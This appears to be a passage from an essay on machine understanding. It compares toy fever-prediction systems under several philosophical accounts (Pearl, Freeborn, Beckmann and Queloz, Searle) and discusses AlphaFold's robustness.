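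Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer reviewed the debate in 2023, when there was less evidence to draw on. They cited a survey of 480 language researchers, who split 51 to 49 per cent on whether a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. The arguments were mostly about behaviour. Optimists pointed to fluent answers and high scores, while sceptics pointed to shortcuts, such as a model that did nearly as well as people on a test of arguments by using words like "not" to predict the correct answers. Mitchell and Krakauer thought that models might have a kind of understanding unlike the human kind, but nobody had yet explained in much detail what it would consist of.

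### Four accounts of machine understanding

Judea Pearl has argued that machines cannot reach human-level intelligence without causal reasoning. If his three levels of reasoning are used as a test, a system must work out what an intervention would do and what would have happened if things had been different. The signs system fails this test. The infection system passes on questions about infection but fails on questions about exposure.

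Answering questions about what would have happened takes more than correct arrows and probabilities. Suppose a nurse asks whether an infected patient with a fever would have had one without the infection. Out of 100 infected people, 80 develop a fever, and about 5 of the 100 would have developed one without the infection. If those 5 are all among the 80, the infection made the difference for 75 of the 80. If none of them are, it made the difference for all 80. The infection system can therefore only place the probability that the infection made the difference between 94 and 100 per cent. Information about how particular bodies react to infection would narrow that range, but information about exposure would not.

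Freeborn sets a lower standard, which doesn't mention causes. A system understands a property of something if it contains an adequate model of that thing, the model tracks the property without memorising examples, stable links connect the model to the world, and the system itself can use the model to derive predictions. One sign that a model hasn't just memorised its data is compression. Stating a rule, and then the details that the rule leaves open, should take less space than listing the data:

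L(rule) + L(data | rule) < L(data)

Here L is a length in bits, and one bit records one yes or no. Listing who has a fever among 1,000 people takes 1,000 bits. Take the two towns again, where 20 and 90 per cent of people have been exposed, and suppose that each system learned its probabilities in the first town. Leaving aside the few bits for the rule itself, the best possible code based on those probabilities would need:

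| System | Bits in the first town | Bits in the second town |
|---|---|---|
| Signs system | 352 | 532 |
| Infection system | 365 | 487 |

In the first town, the signs system compresses the data slightly better. The chain system would come last there, because infection screens off exposure, so a longer rule doesn't compress the data any further. Compression alone would rank the systems in the wrong order. Freeborn avoids this by also requiring predictions to hold under changes that leave the relevant structure intact, and warns that a shortcut compresses the wrong thing. Moving to the second town is such a change, and it puts the infection system ahead.

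Freeborn holds that understanding comes in degrees, and uses planetary motion as an example. Tycho Brahe predicted the planets' positions by interpolating between his observations, which took very little understanding. Kepler derived the positions from an ellipse but had to accept the ellipse as a basic fact. Newton derived the ellipse from an inverse-square force, and Gauss explained the inverse square by the fact that a field spreading evenly from a point in three dimensions weakens in that way. Like Kepler with the ellipse, the infection system takes the infection as given and derives the fever from it. The parallel is imperfect because Newton's force, unlike exposure, is not an earlier event, but it shows that an unexplained starting point need not rule out understanding.

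Real networks may not fit any one of the four descriptions. Freeborn argues that their understanding is usually fragmented, with each fragment reliable for some cases and little connecting them. A network could resemble the infection system when the patient is an adult with pneumonia and the signs system when the patient is a child with measles. Evidence that one fragment works is then no evidence that the others do. Training easily produces such fragmented solutions, and once the error is low, the network has little pressure to replace them with something more unified.

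Beckmann and Queloz rank understanding in three tiers. A model has conceptual understanding if it connects different appearances of the same thing, so that "running a temperature", "39.5 degrees" and the French word "fièvre" all activate the same feature, which affects its output. State-of-the-world understanding also requires the connections between features to match the facts. Principled understanding requires a compact procedure rather than many memorised facts.

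By this measure, even the signs system might understand what a fever is, though not why this patient has one. The chain system might not reach the top tier, because it could store its two links as separate memorised facts. A system with one general procedure for how infections raise the temperature could reach that tier even if it contained nothing about exposure. A system's tier therefore depends more on how general its knowledge is than on how long its causal chains are.

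In 2026, Queloz and Beckmann added a condition about use. On their definition, a model understands what it is doing in a given case when the case correctly activates sound circuitry and that circuitry controls the output. Circuitry is sound to the degree that it reflects the parts of the subject that matter to the task and would therefore give correct answers over a stated range of cases. They distinguish the depth of a model's understanding, which is how accurate and general the circuitry is, from its hold, which is how reliably the circuitry is activated and controls the output.

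| Account | Signs system | Infection system | Chain system | Idle system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearl's levels | None | Some, about infection | More, about exposure too | None while the stamp decides |
| Freeborn | Very little | Some | More | None while the stamp decides |
| Beckmann and Queloz's tiers | Concepts, and a fact about signs | Concepts, and a causal fact | Concepts, and linked causal facts | As for the chain system, but unused |
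| Queloz and Beckmann's definition | Only for familiar patients, if at all | Yes, for treatment | Yes, for treatment and prevention | Depth without hold |

### A chain that the system does not use

The idle system is the hardest to classify. Beckmann and Queloz discuss the objection that a climate model may have no variable for jet streams, yet an informed observer could find them in its numbers, and nobody would say that the model understands jet streams. They answer in part that changing the internal board of the network that plays Othello changes its moves. Changing the idle system's infection feature, however, would not change its prediction of fever, so the prediction doesn't express any understanding of infection.

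Treating the idle system like the signs system would still be a mistake. Queloz and Beckmann describe several ways sound circuitry can fail to determine an output. It may stay inactive, receive a garbled description of the case, be outweighed by competing mechanisms, or have too little computation to finish. Daking Rai and colleagues found that competing mechanisms outweighed reliable ones in language models that made mistakes balancing parentheses. When they strengthened the reliable mechanisms, accuracy rose from about zero to nearly 100 per cent.

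Constantin Venhoff and colleagues found something similar in a model not trained to reason. It already contained patterns for moves such as planning, checking and backtracking, and when a simple classifier chose the next move, the model closed most of the performance gap with a trained reasoning model. The idle system might also need only a modest adjustment, whereas the signs system would first have to learn what causes fevers.

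### The argument that statistics are enough

Deflationists think nobody needs any of these accounts. They argue that a language model only performs arithmetic on lists of numbers, so describing the arithmetic describes everything that happens. The model is trained to predict the next token, and enough word statistics might be all it needs for that. If the statistics explain the output, the word "understanding" explains nothing more, and it encourages people to expect human abilities that the model may lack. On this view, the fever systems differ only in which statistics they contain.

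Queloz and Beckmann accept that the arithmetic is a correct description. But they object that it fits a good diagnosis and a ludicrous one equally well, so it can't help a doctor decide which to trust. Suppose she avoids the word "understanding" and looks for the right kind of pattern-matching instead. She might ask whether the output would change if the disease did, or whether it would stay the same despite irrelevant changes to the notes. She might check that the diagnosis fits with what the model outputs about complications and treatment, or that the model relies on a general rule instead of a store of cases. Philosophers have proposed each of these as the mark of understanding, so Queloz and Beckmann conclude that she is still using the concept under another name.

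This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the differences between the systems don't matter. It works less well against a deflationist who accepts the differences but wants a different word for them. Engineers distinguish sound bridges from unsound ones, and predict how each would behave under loads it has never carried, without attributing understanding to either. Queloz and Beckmann's definition refers to circuits and what controls an output, and a deflationist could adopt it as a definition of trustworthy computation. Queloz and Beckmann would answer that the debate was about these distinctions all along, which would leave only the name in dispute.

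### The argument that grasping needs consciousness

Another objection is that no amount of causal structure would be enough for understanding. In John Searle's 1980 Chinese Room thought experiment, an English speaker who understands no Chinese sits in a room and uses a book of rules to answer Chinese questions in Chinese. His answers convince the people outside that he understands the language. If someone added a chapter on how people catch infections, his answers about fevers would improve, but he still would not know that they were about fevers. If a computer running a program is in the same position, modeling a longer causal chain will not give it understanding either.

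A common reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the man is only part of the system, and the room as a whole understands Chinese. Freeborn's account allows for this, since it doesn't require any single component to understand. Searle answered that if the man memorised the rulebook and left the room, he would be the whole system and still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply can say that the man would then contain a system that understands Chinese even though he doesn't, which sounds strange but is hard to refute. Searle's original argument was about how symbols get their meaning, and he tied this more closely to consciousness in later work.

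Bourget (2015), in *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding*, argues that conscious experience explains grasping better than inference does. Someone who sees no colours might believe that ripe tomatoes are red without grasping it. She could presumably still infer that they match fire engines and differ from limes, so she doesn't seem to lack the ability to draw inferences. *Why Mary left her room* (2023) endorses Bourget's arguments and holds that we grasp something when the objects of our experience match those of our thought. On either view, a system that experiences nothing would not grasp that a patient has a fever, however many causes it represented.

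Xingming Hu argues against this theory and proposes that someone grasps a proposition if and only if she mentally processes it in a way that enables relevant counterfactual reasoning about it. On Hu's account, the infection system could grasp that infection causes fever if machines can count as processing things mentally. Whether it does would depend on which what-if questions are relevant.

The tomato example is persuasive partly because it concerns how something looks. A chemist who sees no colours could explain which pigment makes tomatoes red and predict which varieties will ripen yellow. She would understand why tomatoes are red, even if she missed something about redness. Similarly, an obstetrician who has never been pregnant can understand why preeclampsia raises blood pressure. A defender of the consciousness view could answer that the obstetrician's conscious thinking about the disease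 is itself an experience. This answers the objection, but machine understanding would then depend on whether machines are conscious, which the causal evidence can't settle. The view may be true, but it doesn't distinguish between the four fever systems, so a doctor couldn't use it to choose one.

### AlphaFold and robust control

Richens and Everitt raised an apparent counterexample to their own claim that robust control requires "understanding" in the sense of a causal model. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, very accurately predicts a protein's folded shape from the sequence of its building blocks, called amino acids. But Richens and Everitt cite a 2022 study by Carlos Outeiral and colleagues as evidence that AlphaFold has not improved understanding of the underlying biochemistry. The study found that structure-prediction programs were poor at predicting the path a protein takes as it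 folds. For one classification of these paths, the protein's length was a better predictor than the programs.

That result is mainly about what people can learn from such programs, and AlphaFold could contain information that nobody has managed to extract. To extract such information, Richens and Everitt propose studying the causal model that a system's decisions reveal if the system is robust enough. But there is reason to doubt that AlphaFold is robust in the required sense.

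Amino acids that touch in a folded protein tend to change together over evolution, because a change in one often requires a change in the other. AlphaFold relies heavily on such patterns in related proteins. These patterns are effects of the protein's shape, and they become misleading when someone alters the protein. For example, AlphaFold 2 often predicts nearly the normal shape for a protein with a mutation that prevents it from folding properly.

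AlphaFold is more than a larger signs system, though. James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov found in 2022 that it can rate the quality of a proposed structure without evolutionary data, which suggests it has learned something about the physical forces that hold a protein together. On Freeborn's account, that would be a fragment of understanding. AlphaFold isn't robust to every relevant change, so it doesn't refute Richens and Everitt, but it shows how much a system can achieve without meeting their condition. A biologist who needs the shape of an ordinary protein can use AlphaFold's prediction without knowing how the protein folds.

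AlphaFold's gap is also different from the infection system's. It goes from the amino acid sequence, the distal cause, to the final shape, and seems to contain little about the steps between. A fever system with the same gap would represent that exposure leads to fever but not that infection comes between them.

### Whether one causal link is enough

The infection system has a good claim to limited understanding. It can answer questions about what would happen if a drug cleared the infection, and its answers stay correct when exposure becomes more common. Leaving out exposure does not make the link from infection to fever any less real. If it did, the same objection would apply to the chain system, since every causal account has to stop somewhere.

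A critic could answer that understanding means seeing how things are connected, an idea that Beckmann and Queloz trace through several philosophers and find in the Latin roots of "comprehension". A system with only one link has very little to connect. The infection system might contain only an instruction to predict a fever with a probability of 0.8 whenever a patient is infected. It would then be like the boy who can repeat that faulty wiring burned down his house. It also cannot recognise when its link will fail. If the germ also gives off a toxin that causes fever directly, nothing in the system indicates that exposure is worth checking.

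These are serious weaknesses, but adding distal causes would not fix most of them. The chain system has only two links, and it could store both as bare instructions. A system that represents how immune signals raise the temperature would understand the fever better than one that represents where the patient caught the germ. A critic who thinks that one bare link doesn't amount to understanding should therefore ask for the steps between cause and effect, or for more connections of any kind. The toxin is an exception, but it makes exposure a proximate cause too, so the infection system fails there even as a model of proximate causes.

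The argument that a system modeling only proximate causes does not understand what it says holds only if the system can do no more than repeat that the infection caused the fever. If it can also use that link to work out what would happen if the infection cleared, or if the patient had never had it, then it understands part of why the patient has a fever.

### The range of questions

How much causal structure a system needs depends on what people will ask it. A nurse deciding which patients need their temperature taken could use the signs system, as long as nobody on the ward has been sitting by a stove. A doctor choosing a drug needs to know the link from infection to fever. A hospital manager deciding whether to restrict visitors needs to know how exposure affects fever. A system that contained only that relation, with no infection in between, would serve her better than the infection system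 but would be useless to the doctor. Neither system understands fever better than the other in general, but the chain system can answer both the manager and the doctor.

Queloz and Beckmann build this into their definition by attributing understanding only for a stated task and range of cases. However, someone could choose a range so narrow that almost any system qualifies. For example, the signs system never makes an avoidable mistake if the range includes only typical patients and the only question is whether they have a fever. The range should therefore reflect how people will use the system and include the follow-up questions they would naturally ask. Someone who hears that a patient will have a fever usually wants to know what can be done about it, and including that question is enough to disqualify the signs system.

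People may also ask about diseases that were unknown when the system was trained. Beckmann and Queloz distinguish crystallised understanding, which a model acquires in training and then stays fixed, from fluid understanding, which would let it work out a new principle while answering. Suppose a doctor describes a new germ that spreads through water and causes fever by damaging the part of the brain that controls temperature, without infecting the rest of the body. The stored chain from exposure through infection to fever could mislead the chain system. A system that had no stored chain but could build a correct one from the doctor's description would give better advice.
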